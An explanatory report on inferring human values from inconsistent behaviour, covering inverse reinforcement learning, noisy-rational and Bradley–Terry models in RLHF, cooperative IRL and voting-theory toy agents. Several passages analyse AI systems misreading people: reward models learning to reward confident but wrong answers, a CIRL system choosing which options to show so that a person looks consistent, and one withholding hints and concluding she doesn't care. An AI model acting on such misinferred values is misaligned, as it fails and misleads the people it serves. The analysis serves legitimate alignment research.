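# Inferring Human Values from Inconsistent Behaviour: Why Toy Models of Irrationality Understate the Problem

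## How values are inferred from behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from evidence such as their behaviour, so that an AI system can act on those wants. Researchers turned to it because people are bad at writing down what they want in a form that a machine can follow. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best strategy is to dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again. If the robot could learn the goal by watching people, nobody would have to state it.

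People often act against what they say they want. Suppose a woman tells her digital assistant that she wants to quit smoking, then buys a packet of cigarettes the same evening. She may like smoking and have said she wants to quit only because people are expected to say so, or she may want to quit and have given in to a craving. A helpful assistant might remind her when she is running low in the first case, and suggest a walk home that avoids the shop in the second. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses nearly the same example and points out that a model could predict a smoker's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

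A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action to represent how much the agent wants it, so it also fixes how much better one thing is than another. A policy is the complete rule for what an agent would do in every situation. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, including all its biases and mistakes. If the smoker really does want to quit, her reward function puts a smoke-free life above cigarettes, her planner includes the craving, and her policy includes buying a packet on the way home. The assistant directly observes only a few pieces of the policy.

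Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual name for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumed planner. Economists use a closely related approach called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields started independently and converged on much the same mathematics.

### Running a planner backwards

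Given a reward function, a planner produces behaviour. Inference runs the other way. The learner assumes a planner, takes a candidate reward function, and asks how probable the observed behaviour would be if the person had that reward function and planned in that way. It repeats this for every candidate and combines the answers with how plausible each candidate was to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the result, where R is a reward function:

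$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The first factor on the right depends on the planner. Without a planner, that factor is undefined, so the behaviour is not evidence for any particular values.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do something like this whenever they watch each other. Their example is a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops, turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or just finished one errand and started on the next, or she may be erratic. Because all three explanations fit what an onlooker would see, Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed and say that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of people's goals.

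The classic version of IRL assumed an optimal planner, which always picks the action with the highest total reward. That assumption is brittle because an optimal planner who wanted to quit smoking would never buy cigarettes. Buying a single packet would therefore rule out the possibility that a smoker wanted to quit, whatever she had said and however often she had walked past the shop without buying any.

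### Noisy rationality

The standard repair is to let the person make errors, with bad errors rarer than small ones. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that a person chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(a))$$

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a, including later rewards. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random and reveals nothing about the person's values, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

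With only two options, X and Y, the formula takes a simpler form. Write u for βQ, so that the noise level is absorbed into the units of value, and divide through by the numerator:

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_X - u_Y))}$$

If X is worth one unit more than Y, the person picks X about 73 per cent of the time. A gap of two units gives 88 per cent, and no gap gives 50. Because only the difference matters, adding ten units to both options leaves these percentages unchanged, so no number of choices could reveal the absolute value of either option.

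Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about the smoker, that not buying is worth one unit more to her than buying, and that buying is worth one unit more than not buying. Because she said she wants to quit, it starts out 80 per cent confident in the first. The probability of a purchase is 27 per cent under the first hypothesis and 73 per cent under the second. One purchase lowers the assistant's confidence in the first hypothesis to about 60 per cent, a second lowers it to 35 per cent, and five in a row lower it to less than 3 per cent.

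The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion may well be wrong. The formula treats each purchase as independent of the others. Five independent mistakes in the same direction would be unlikely, so the assistant concludes that the purchases were not mistakes. But a craving pushes a person the same way every evening, so any mistakes it causes are not independent.

It is also unclear whether the noise in the formula represents mistakes, because economists derive the same formula without assuming that anyone makes them. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, each person always chooses the best option, but the researcher can't see everything that makes it best, such as a mood or a bad knee. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, choices look random in exactly the proportions that the noisy-rational formula predicts. So when someone picks the option with the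 lower estimated value, the formula is equally compatible with an error and with a good reason that nobody recorded. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, but it is crucial for an assistant deciding whether to talk the person out of the choice.

Baker and colleagues found some evidence that people explain others' detours partly by changes of goal, whereas the basic formula attributes them only to randomness. They showed 16 people animations of agents moving through mazes and asked along the way which goal each agent was heading for. Their simplest model gave each agent one fixed goal, so it could explain a detour only by a low β, meaning that the agent pursued its goal sloppily. A model in which the goal could change along the way matched the participants' judgements best. The mazes were very simple, and the study tested how people interpret others' behaviour, not how people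 choose.

### The same formula in today's language models

Developers of AI chatbots still commonly use the two-option form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response just names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores each response. They adjust it so that the two-option formula, applied to the difference between two responses' scores, matches the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language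 model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In this literature the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models that learn from pairwise comparisons. Not all reward models use it. *IRPM* (2026) also describes it as common practice for models that output a single score, but discusses newer reward models that developers train by reinforcement learning to reason about the responses they judge.

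Like the smoker's lapses, the annotators' lapses need not be random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a person labelling responses may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many annotators do this consistently, the formula cannot identify it as an error, and the best-fitting reward model gives extra points for sounding sure.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

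In ordinary IRL the AI system only observes people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults with this arrangement. First, a robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from watching people in the morning would try to get coffee for itself, when it should be getting coffee for the person. Second, and less obviously, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

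Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a person knows the reward function and an AI system must infer it from the person's actions while helping them. Both players receive the same reward, determined by the person's reward function. They start with a shared prior over what that function might be, and each observes the other's actions. This setup gives the AI system a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, even though teaching is not a separate goal.

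In one example from the paper, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Without the robot, she would make two staples. If she did that here, the robot would infer that she favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her best action is therefore one that an ordinary IRL system would misread, because it assumes she maximises her immediate reward.

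A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot, that together earn the most reward. The robot's inferences are correct only if the person follows hers, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow a coordinated policy is "clearly infeasible in reality". If the robot assumes that the smoker is following the optimal policy, it cannot treat her smoking as a lapse. It must conclude either that she wants to smoke or that she is smoking to teach it something.

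Later papers call CIRL games assistance games. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that this choice of assumption can determine whether the robot builds the right thing, even when the person makes no mistakes. In their example, a person and a robot are stacking blocks towards one of two shapes. For the first shape, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the person wants the first shape, the robot gives it a 25 per cent chance, and she puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone infers that people who want the second shape would do the same half the time, so its confidence in the first shape rises to 40 per cent at most, however rational it takes her to be. It then builds the wrong shape, and no move available to her would have prevented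 this. A robot that expects her to be teaching can read the same block as a signal and get the goal right in one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note a worry from earlier alignment research that a robot that expects teaching may be more sensitive to error about whether the person is trying to teach. They reply that this expectation at least makes the robot more responsive to what she does.

### Why the planner matters

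If the assistant only had to imitate the smoker, it could ignore planners. It would need her policy, or enough examples of it, and it would buy cigarettes whenever she would.

One reason to want the reward function as well is that circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied so little that past sales could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the owners would behave under other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off and increased tax revenue. Work of this kind can mostly assume that people's choices reflect what they want.

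Helping someone do better than she does on her own is harder than imitating her. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate her. To improve on her behaviour, the system needs a model of her mistakes so that it can identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. The designers can't get this model by the usual method of rewarding better predictions, because "she wants to smoke" and "she wants to quit and keeps failing" may predict the same cigarette purchases.

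A change of planner is enough to reverse the verdict on the smoker. Suppose the assistant assumes that a craving adds two units to the pull of buying without adding anything to what she values. A woman who wants to quit now buys 73 per cent of the time, and one who is happy to smoke 95 per cent of the time. After the same five purchases the assistant's confidence that she wants to quit stands at 52 per cent, where the noisy-rational planner had left it under 3. (After ten it would be down to 22, because even this planner expects her to resist about one evening in four, and she never has.)

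Evans and colleagues ran a version of this with a simulated agent that ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that assumed the agent's only irrationality was random noise concluded that it preferred doughnuts. A learner that also allowed for a pull towards whatever is nearby gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. That is only slightly better than even odds, and three meals could hardly justify more confidence. But both learners had the same evidence, so they disagreed only because they assumed different planners.

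According to the Arbital essay, the simple formula is still good enough in narrow domains where people act more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in that domain. Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The same approach probably would not carry over to designing a city or running a company, according to the essay, and describing human error would probably be no easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

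The assumed planner can range from a formula with one noise parameter to a complete model of a person. The noisy-rational formula doesn't cover even a toy agent that takes a majority vote among three preference orderings, and a human brain is much messier. How much of the real structure of human choice must the planner contain?

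## The agent with three orderings

Researchers can test a learning method on a made-up agent because they know exactly what the agent wants and can compare that with what the method infers. A short 2017 post proposed a simple irrational agent for such tests. It grew out of discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. The concern was that a method might learn the values of a perfectly rational agent but fail badly on one with a more realistic psychology.

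The agent knows which outcome each action leads to and has three preference orderings over all the outcomes. If one action's outcome beats the others according to at least two of the orderings, the agent always takes that action. Otherwise, it picks at random among all the available actions, even those that every ordering ranks near the bottom. The post describes the agent as a democracy of three subagents, which acts when two of them agree and otherwise deadlocks.

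With two options and no ties in the rankings, one option always gets at least two of the three votes, so the agent makes the same choice from a given pair every time.

### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

Suppose the agent is choosing between a sandwich (A), a burger (B) and a salad (C), and write ≻ for "ranks above". The agent has three orderings: A≻B≻C by cost, B≻C≻A by taste and C≻A≻B by health.

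The agent takes the sandwich over the burger because of cost and health, the burger over the salad because of cost and taste, and the salad over the sandwich because of taste and health. Its choices run in a circle even though each ordering is consistent, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. When all three lunches are available, each ordering ranks a different one first, so the agent picks at random and takes each a third of the time.

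No reward function fits these choices, since it would have to score the sandwich above the burger, the burger above the salad and the salad above the sandwich. Adding noise doesn't help. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the noisy-rational formula fits best when all three lunches have the same value, and it then predicts that every choice is a coin toss. But the agent always takes the sandwich over the burger. The formula treats inconsistency as random departures from a stable ranking, while this agent has no stable ranking and doesn't choose randomly when offered two lunches.

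Deadlocks cause a different mismatch, which appears if the menu also includes a stale, greasy and overpriced pie that all three orderings put last. The agent never picks the pie when the only alternative is one other lunch, but when all four lunches are available it deadlocks and picks the pie a quarter of the time. Under the noisy-rational formula, the odds between the pie and the salad depend only on the values of those two lunches, so adding a sandwich and a burger to the menu can't change those odds.

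### Two readings of the rule

With three or more options, "beats the others according to at least two of the orderings" is ambiguous. On the shared-favourite reading, at least two orderings rank the same option first. On the head-to-head reading, at least two orderings rank the option above each rival, but not necessarily the same two for each rival.

The two readings give different behaviour when the orderings are A≻B≻C, C≻B≻A and B≻A≻C. Each ordering ranks a different option first, so on the shared-favourite reading the agent is deadlocked and picks at random. On the head-to-head reading it always picks B, because B beats both A and C by two votes to one. The post's remark that the agent acts when two subagents agree fits the shared-favourite reading better. With only two options, the readings give the same behaviour, so the results below about pairs hold on both.

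### What the choices reveal

An observer who knew how the agent worked could recover all three orderings from the cycle of lunches. No ordering can agree with all three choices in a cycle, because it would then be circular itself, so each agrees with at most two. The three orderings can therefore supply at most six votes, and the choices need all six, because each needs at least two. Every ordering must then agree with exactly two choices and disagree with one, and each must disagree with a different one. A≻B≻C is the only ordering that disagrees with "salad over sandwich" and agrees with the other two choices. The other two orderings can be found the same way.

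Consistent choices reveal less about the agent's orderings. Suppose the agent takes A over B, B over C and A over C. All three orderings might be A≻B≻C, with C always last. But two copies of A≻B≻C and one of C≻B≻A would produce the same choices, even though one ordering ranks C first. In total, nine different combinations of three orderings fit these pairwise choices. Letting the agent choose from all three options at once rules out only one of the nine on the shared-favourite reading, and none on the head-to-head reading.

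So the agent that looks irrational reveals more about its preferences than the one that looks rational. But an observer can only infer them by knowing that there are exactly three orderings with one vote each, and nobody has that kind of information about a person.

### How many orderings?

Three is the smallest number of orderings that can produce a cycle. If the agent had two orderings of unequal weight, the heavier one would decide every pair. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, prove a version of this for a wide class of ways to combine preferences. They also cite experiments, going back to Amos Tversky's in 1969, in which people's choices systematically form cycles. A model of a person as two conflicting systems, such as reason and emotion, could not explain those cycles if the systems simply voted.

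With no limit on the number of orderings, a majority vote can produce any pattern of pairwise choices, as McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*. For each pair of outcomes where the pattern requires X to beat Y, we can add two orderings. One starts with X and then Y, followed by all the other outcomes in some order. The other starts with those remaining outcomes in reverse order and ends with X and then Y. Both rank X above Y, and they disagree about every other pair, so those votes cancel. Together, the orderings added for all the pairs produce the whole pattern.

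For m outcomes, this takes m(m−1) orderings, the number Shelah gives for McGarvey's proof in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, so ten outcomes would take 90. Later constructions need fewer orderings. A simple one by Milans, Schreiber and West (2011), in *Acyclic sets in k-majority tournaments*, never needs more than 2m−1, or 19 for ten outcomes. Kalai (2004), in *Social Indeterminacy*, extended the theorem from simple majority voting to many other voting rules, subject to a condition on each individual's voting power.

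McGarvey's theorem implies that any set of pairwise choices could come from a person who has some number of conflicting preference orderings and follows the majority. A value learner that assumes this model can't predict the person's choice from a pair it hasn't seen, because some collection of orderings fits the existing data with either choice.

Fixing the number of orderings at three makes the model much more informative. Mathematicians study such agents as majority tournaments, in which one outcome beats another if most of the orderings rank it higher. *Dominating sets in k-majority tournaments* (Alon, Brightwell and colleagues, 2006) proves that with three orderings there is always a shortlist of at most three outcomes such that every other outcome loses to at least one of them. If no single outcome beats all the others, some three outcomes that form a cycle make such a shortlist. The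 paper also gives an example with seven outcomes in which a shortlist of two is never enough, because for any two outcomes there is a third that beats both.

The agent's inconsistency is also limited. Milans and colleagues show that among n outcomes, there are always at least √n over which the agent's choices follow a single consistent ranking. For any two of the orderings, a classical theorem guarantees a set of at least √n outcomes that they rank either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. If the two orderings agree on this set, they form a majority and determine the agent's choices. If they are opposites, they cancel out, and the third ordering determines every choice. With 10,000 outcomes, an agent with three orderings is therefore consistent over some set of at least 100. For almost all possible patterns of choice among 10,000 outcomes, the largest consistent set contains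 27 outcomes or fewer.

### Green and Hojman's generalisation

In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (2007), the economists Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman developed the same idea into a general theory of irrational choice. They explain a person's choices as a compromise among conflicting preferences that she holds at the same time. They infer these preferences from her choices and use them to judge whether a change would make her better off. In general, more than one set of preferences fits the choices, so they characterise all the sets that fit and use them to compute upper and lower bounds on the change in her welfare.

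These bounds can be very wide. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) gives the example of someone who always chooses x over y. Green and Hojman's approach shows that a majority of her preferences favour x, but not how many preferences she has or how large the majority is. She may be better off with x by every preference she holds, and she can't be better off with y by all of them. Nothing stronger follows, because the minority preference might matter more to her well-being than to her decisions, and because rankings don't show how strong a preference is. Applied to the smoker who buys a packet every evening, the method would show that most of her motives favour buying, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether she would be better off without cigarettes.

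Their later paper broadens the class of rules that might combine the preferences. The main requirement is monotonicity, which means that if the agent already chooses an option, moving it up in some of the preferences never makes the agent drop it. Green and Hojman prove that almost every such rule can produce any pattern of choices from pairs and larger sets, given a suitable mix of preferences. They acknowledge that choice data alone could therefore never refute the general model, but suggest that this may be a strength, since experiments have found people making every logically possible pattern of choices among three options.

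The three-ordering agent cannot produce one of those patterns. In an example from Green and Hojman, a person dividing a dollar with someone else can keep all of it, give away a quarter or give away half. When offered any two of these options, she chooses the more selfish one, but when offered all three, she gives away a quarter. Psychologists call this the compromise effect.

Two motives can explain why a person takes the middle option from three but not from a pair, if the rule changes with the number of options. Suppose selfishness has 60 per cent of the weight and fairness has 40. With two options, the heavier motive decides, so the person keeps everything rather than taking the middle option. With three, each motive gives one point to its favourite, 0.7 to its second choice and none to its last. The middle option then scores 0.7, against 0.6 for keeping everything and 0.4 for giving away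 half. The three-ordering agent can't reliably choose this way on either reading of its rule. An option that it always takes from three must have a majority over each of the other two, so the agent would also take that option from a pair. The toy agent therefore reproduces cycles but not this other well-documented kind of human inconsistency.

### When all three orderings agree

The 2017 post suggests a minimal test for a value learning method. If all three orderings rank outcome X above outcome Y, an AI system that has learned from the agent should not bring about Y when it could bring about X. This should be the easy case, because the system doesn't have to choose which part of the agent to side with.

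The method from the previous section can still fail the test, as an example constructed for this report shows. The agent's three orderings are W≻Z≻X≻Y, Z≻X≻Y≻W and X≻Y≻W≻Z. Y comes immediately below X in each of them. For example, Y might be the same lunch as X, served cold.

| Pair | Votes | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3 to 0 | X |
| Y and W | 2 to 1 | Y |
| W and Z | 2 to 1 | W |
| Z and X | 2 to 1 | Z |
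| X and W | 2 to 1 | X |
| Z and Y | 2 to 1 | Z |

The first four rows form a cycle: X over Y, Y over W, W over Z, and Z over X. Suppose the learner has seen the agent make one choice between X and Y, ten choices from each of the other three pairs in the cycle, and none from the pairs in the last two rows. It fits the two-option formula to these 31 choices.

Let d be the amount by which the fitted value of Y exceeds that of X. The ten-fold choices favour Y over W, W over Z and Z over X, and by symmetry the best fit divides d equally between these three steps. The logarithm of the probability of the data is then

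$$\ell(d) = -\log\left(1+e^{d}\right) - 30\log\left(1+e^{-d/3}\right)$$

The best fit is where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{10}{1+e^{d/3}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The solution is d ≈ 6.6. The learner therefore concludes that the cold lunch is worth 6.6 units more than the hot one, and predicts that the agent would choose the hot one about once in 730 tries. The one time the learner saw this choice, the agent chose the hot lunch. The learner treats that as a rare error because doing so lets it assign a probability of 90 per cent to each of the other thirty choices. An assistant that acted on these values would serve the lunch cold, even though every part of the agent prefers it hot.

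The fit still puts Y ahead of X by about 1.3 units when every other pair is compared only twice as often as X and Y, rather than ten times as often. If X and Y are never compared, Y's fitted advantage grows without limit.

Balanced data avoid the problem. If the learner sees equally many choices from all six pairs, the best fit rates X and Z equally, about 1.1 units above Y and W. Balanced data would work for any three-ordering agent. If all three orderings rank X above Y, any outcome that loses to Y also loses to X, because the two orderings that rank Y above it rank X higher still. X also beats Y, so X has more wins than Y, and with balanced data the formula ranks outcomes by their number of wins.

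Real data are unlikely to be balanced in this way. Hardly anyone has to choose between a hot lunch and the same lunch served cold, because the answer is obvious. A learner that relies on everyday behaviour will therefore tend to have the least data on the comparisons where the right answer is most obvious.

Deferring to the agent one choice at a time doesn't help either. Suppose the agent starts with X and an assistant offers it a series of swaps. The agent accepts Z for X, then W for Z, then Y for W. It has approved every swap, but all three of its orderings rank Y below X. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, studied the same problem in elections, where the winner of a series of majority votes can be worse for every voter than a candidate eliminated along the way.

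The agent itself fails the test, so a system that imitated it perfectly would fail too. The agent deadlocks when all four outcomes are available, and a quarter of the time it picks Y even though X is available.

### Circular preferences and CIRL

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI system's own actions affect which choices it gets to see. Another post from the discussions at MIRI used circular preferences to show how this can go wrong. A person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A when she has only two options. When she has all three, she picks A one time in six, B two times in six and C three times in six. The AI system can show her any two of the options or, at a small cost, all three. It considers two hypotheses about her reward function equally likely:

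| | A | B | C | Cost of showing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Because CIRL assumes that the person plays optimally, the system expects that if it shows her B and C, she will pick whichever is worth 10. Showing all three would earn only 9 after the cost, and leaving out B or C could exclude the best option. So it shows her B and C. She picks B, and the system assigns much more probability to hypothesis 1.

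If the system had shown her all three options, she would have chosen C most often, which points towards hypothesis 2. If it had shown her A and B, she would have picked A, which is worthless under both hypotheses. The system might know the exact probability of each of her responses in advance and still infer her values by assuming that she plays optimally. It has therefore "learned" a consistent set of values by showing her only the options over which she looks consistent.

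The post grants that a CIRL system still moves towards the correct reward function if the person is only noisily rational or slightly biased towards some actions. If her preferences are circular, there is no correct reward function for it to move towards. Adding more hypotheses to the original two would not help, because every reward function either ranks the three options consistently or assigns some of them equal value, so none would reproduce her choices. The post recommends that the system remain uncertain in such cases and keep looking for other ways to find out what she prefers, including what she would prefer her preferences to be.

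### What the toy agent leaves out

The second half of the 2017 post describes what a value learning method would have to deal with in a human brain. People do at least some reasoning about consequences, so their thinking presumably includes rough rules for judging how desirable an outcome is overall. According to the post, it seems necessary but not sufficient for a value learning method to infer these rules and take them into account.

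As the smoker's lapses suggest, the method can't rely on people choosing whatever these rules rate highest. According to the post, though, people's choices and the rules' ratings should correlate strongly in some circumstances.

The assistant also can't assume that the rules apply to states of the world, since they might apply to actions taken in particular states. If the smoker's rules favour having no cigarettes in the house, the assistant can help by throwing them away. If they favour the act of refusing a cigarette, throwing the packet away removes her chance to refuse one. This problem doesn't arise for the toy agent because its orderings rank only outcomes.

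The method also cannot assume that the rules use all the important information the person has taken in. She may have seen the health warning on the packet without it affecting how good a cigarette seems to her at that moment.

The post nevertheless says that the task is "not as hopeless as it seems", for two reasons. The first is an assumption that the process that turns people's observations into actions divides, at least approximately, into parts with different functions, so a learner could look for the part that evaluates and model it separately. The second is that selection has favoured parts that perform well, at least to some extent, so the learner can give little weight to explanations in which they work terribly. Both reasons are plausible but rather weak. A part only somewhat selected for performance can still make large and systematic errors, and the claim that a brain divides neatly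 enough to be useful needs evidence other than people's choices. The post is clear that all this goes far beyond what CIRL could infer.

The toy agent is simpler than a person in several other ways. Its three orderings always have one vote each, whereas a person's concern for health might count for a lot in the morning and hardly at all by the evening. (The voting rule doesn't settle the separate question of how to combine the orderings into a single verdict about what is good for the agent.) Each ordering is complete, so the agent already ranks outcomes it has never come across. The orderings are also fixed, so eating salad repeatedly would not change the agent's taste for it.

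Most importantly for interpreting its behaviour, the agent always knows what each action will lead to. When it takes the burger over the salad, at least two of its orderings must rank the burger higher. A person who takes the burger may wrongly believe the salad has nuts in it, or may not have noticed the salad on the menu.

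## What the person notices, believes and plans for

Because people have to guess what their choices will lead to, a learner must work out what they believe as well as what they want. It also has to allow for things they didn't notice and consequences they didn't think far enough ahead to consider.

### Belief and desire

Suppose a woman could walk to a café after work, but the café is sometimes closed. The walk takes 3 units of effort, and she gets nothing if it is closed. She might think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is open and value a meal there at 10. The trip is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 before subtracting the 3 for the walk, so she goes home. Or she might think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is open and value the meal at only 2.5. The trip is again worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, so she goes home.

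Watching her for longer, or on days when the walk is shorter, doesn't help, because under both hypotheses she goes whenever the walk's disutility is less than 2. Adding noise makes no difference, since the noisy-rational formula depends on the same total.

New information does separate the two hypotheses. Suppose a friend tells her that the café is open tonight, and she believes it. Under the first hypothesis she loves the food, so the trip is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and she will go. Under the second she only quite likes it, so the trip is worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and she will stay away. The message is worth a lot to her in the first case and nothing in the second, so an assistant that can't tell the cases apart doesn't know whether to interrupt her with it.

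In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans (who led the doughnut study) give some messier examples. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted something else, such as the walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences. The learner can also make the opposite error and treat a sensible plan as a mistake, because the person knows more than it assumes.

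Economists have studied how much of this could in principle be inferred from behaviour. In Rawat and Rust's analysis, even knowing a person's policy exactly isn't enough to determine all of her reward function, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and her discount factor, which is how much less a reward counts for each period of delay. There are far too many unknowns. With ten situations and two actions, the policy consists of ten probabilities, one for each situation. The rewards, beliefs and discount factor come to more than 200 numbers, mostly because she could have a separate belief about how likely each action is to lead from each situation to each of the others.

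Researchers therefore have to assume part of the answer. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the beliefs by counting what happened after each action. But suppose the café is open on 80 per cent of evenings, and the woman went twice, found it closed both times and gave up. A researcher who assumed rational expectations would take her to know the true figure, and would conclude that she doesn't much like the food. Rawat and Rust call the assumption strong, and point out that IRL methods that don't model beliefs still make it implicitly.

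Even a researcher who knows the person's beliefs and discount factor can't determine the rewards from behaviour alone. A common solution is to fix the reward of one action in every situation, for example by assuming that going home is always worth zero. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, but the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. The researcher may discover the mistake only when circumstances change and the model's predictions fail.

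Researchers can also assume the rewards and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the economists recovered what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the servers played suboptimally. This approach is convincing because servers clearly want to win, whereas an assistant is usually unsure what the person wants.

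A third option is to watch the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a theorem that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Roughly, many reward functions that fit the behaviour in the first environment make wrong predictions in the second. But the learner has to know what the person believes about both environments. If the woman moves to a city where cafés stay open late but doesn't know that they do, she will keep going home.

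### When a person can't do what she wants

A learner can also misjudge what someone can do. The MIRI post that criticised CIRL for its handling of circular preferences gives a second example, in which a person wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The AI system can solve the puzzle outright. It may even know that she can't, and be able to predict that she will give up without a hint.

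CIRL nevertheless interprets her behaviour as optimal play. She is physically able to write down the right answer, and an optimal player who wanted to solve the puzzle would do so. When she gives up, the system therefore infers that she didn't want to solve it. If giving a hint carries any penalty for the system, its best strategy is never to give one, and it becomes more confident each time she gives up that she isn't interested. A hint would have helped her, and her reaction to it would have shown that she wanted the solution.

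Steinhardt and Evans describe the general form of this error. If the learner wrongly treats an action as available to someone, it may infer that she places a high value on not taking it.

Giving the learner a model of her beliefs would not be enough to fix this. The answer to the puzzle follows from things she already knows, so an ideal reasoner with the same information would have found it. The planner also needs to include the limits of her reasoning and memory. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that watches someone's keystrokes as she repeatedly forgets her passwords and resets them. Standard models of agents with limited information have trouble representing this, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others. The learner might infer that resetting passwords is her goal.

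### Attention

A driver who knows that ice is slippery can still skid because she didn't notice the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, built a planner that can make this kind of mistake. They use "attention-aware inverse planning" to mean inferring from people's actions what they tend to notice or ignore.

The planner first selects a set of objects to attend to. It then plans optimally as if nothing else were there. The probability of selecting a set C is

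$$P(C) \propto \exp\big(V(C) - |C| + H(C)\big)$$

V(C) is the reward the resulting plan would earn with all the ignored objects still on the road. |C| is the number of objects in the set, so each one adds a unit of effort. H(C) is the driver's bias towards or against noticing particular kinds of object.

In the driving task, a simulated driver moves up a grid towards a goal worth 100 points. She loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty itself, but the car slips sideways on it 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the driver's bias against ice is −10 per patch, so that she loses 11 points in total by attending to a patch. If the worst that can happen is slipping into a cone, attending to the ice saves her at most 4 points, so she will almost always ignore it. If she could slip into a parked car, she stands to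 lose about 200 points, counting the goal she won't reach. A 10 per cent risk of that is an expected loss of 20 points, so she will almost always attend to the ice.

In one scenario, a driver with this bias crosses the first patch of ice but avoids the second. A driver whose bias is ten times as strong crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

Ordinary IRL assumes the driver has seen the ice. If she drives over it, the available explanations are that she likes driving on ice, acts partly at random, or cares less about what happens later. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated drives. They gave the IRL method the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars, and let it add a bonus for ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed each of two patches between the cones about equally often, while the reconstructed driver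 largely avoided the second. The reconstructed driver was also more erratic and sometimes missed the goal.

A poor fit is useful because it lets the researcher see that the assumed planner is wrong. The café example gave no such sign, since both explanations fitted perfectly. However, Banerjee and colleagues picked the present scenario to show that the failure can happen. In other scenarios, a liking for ice might fit well enough that nobody would suspect the planner.

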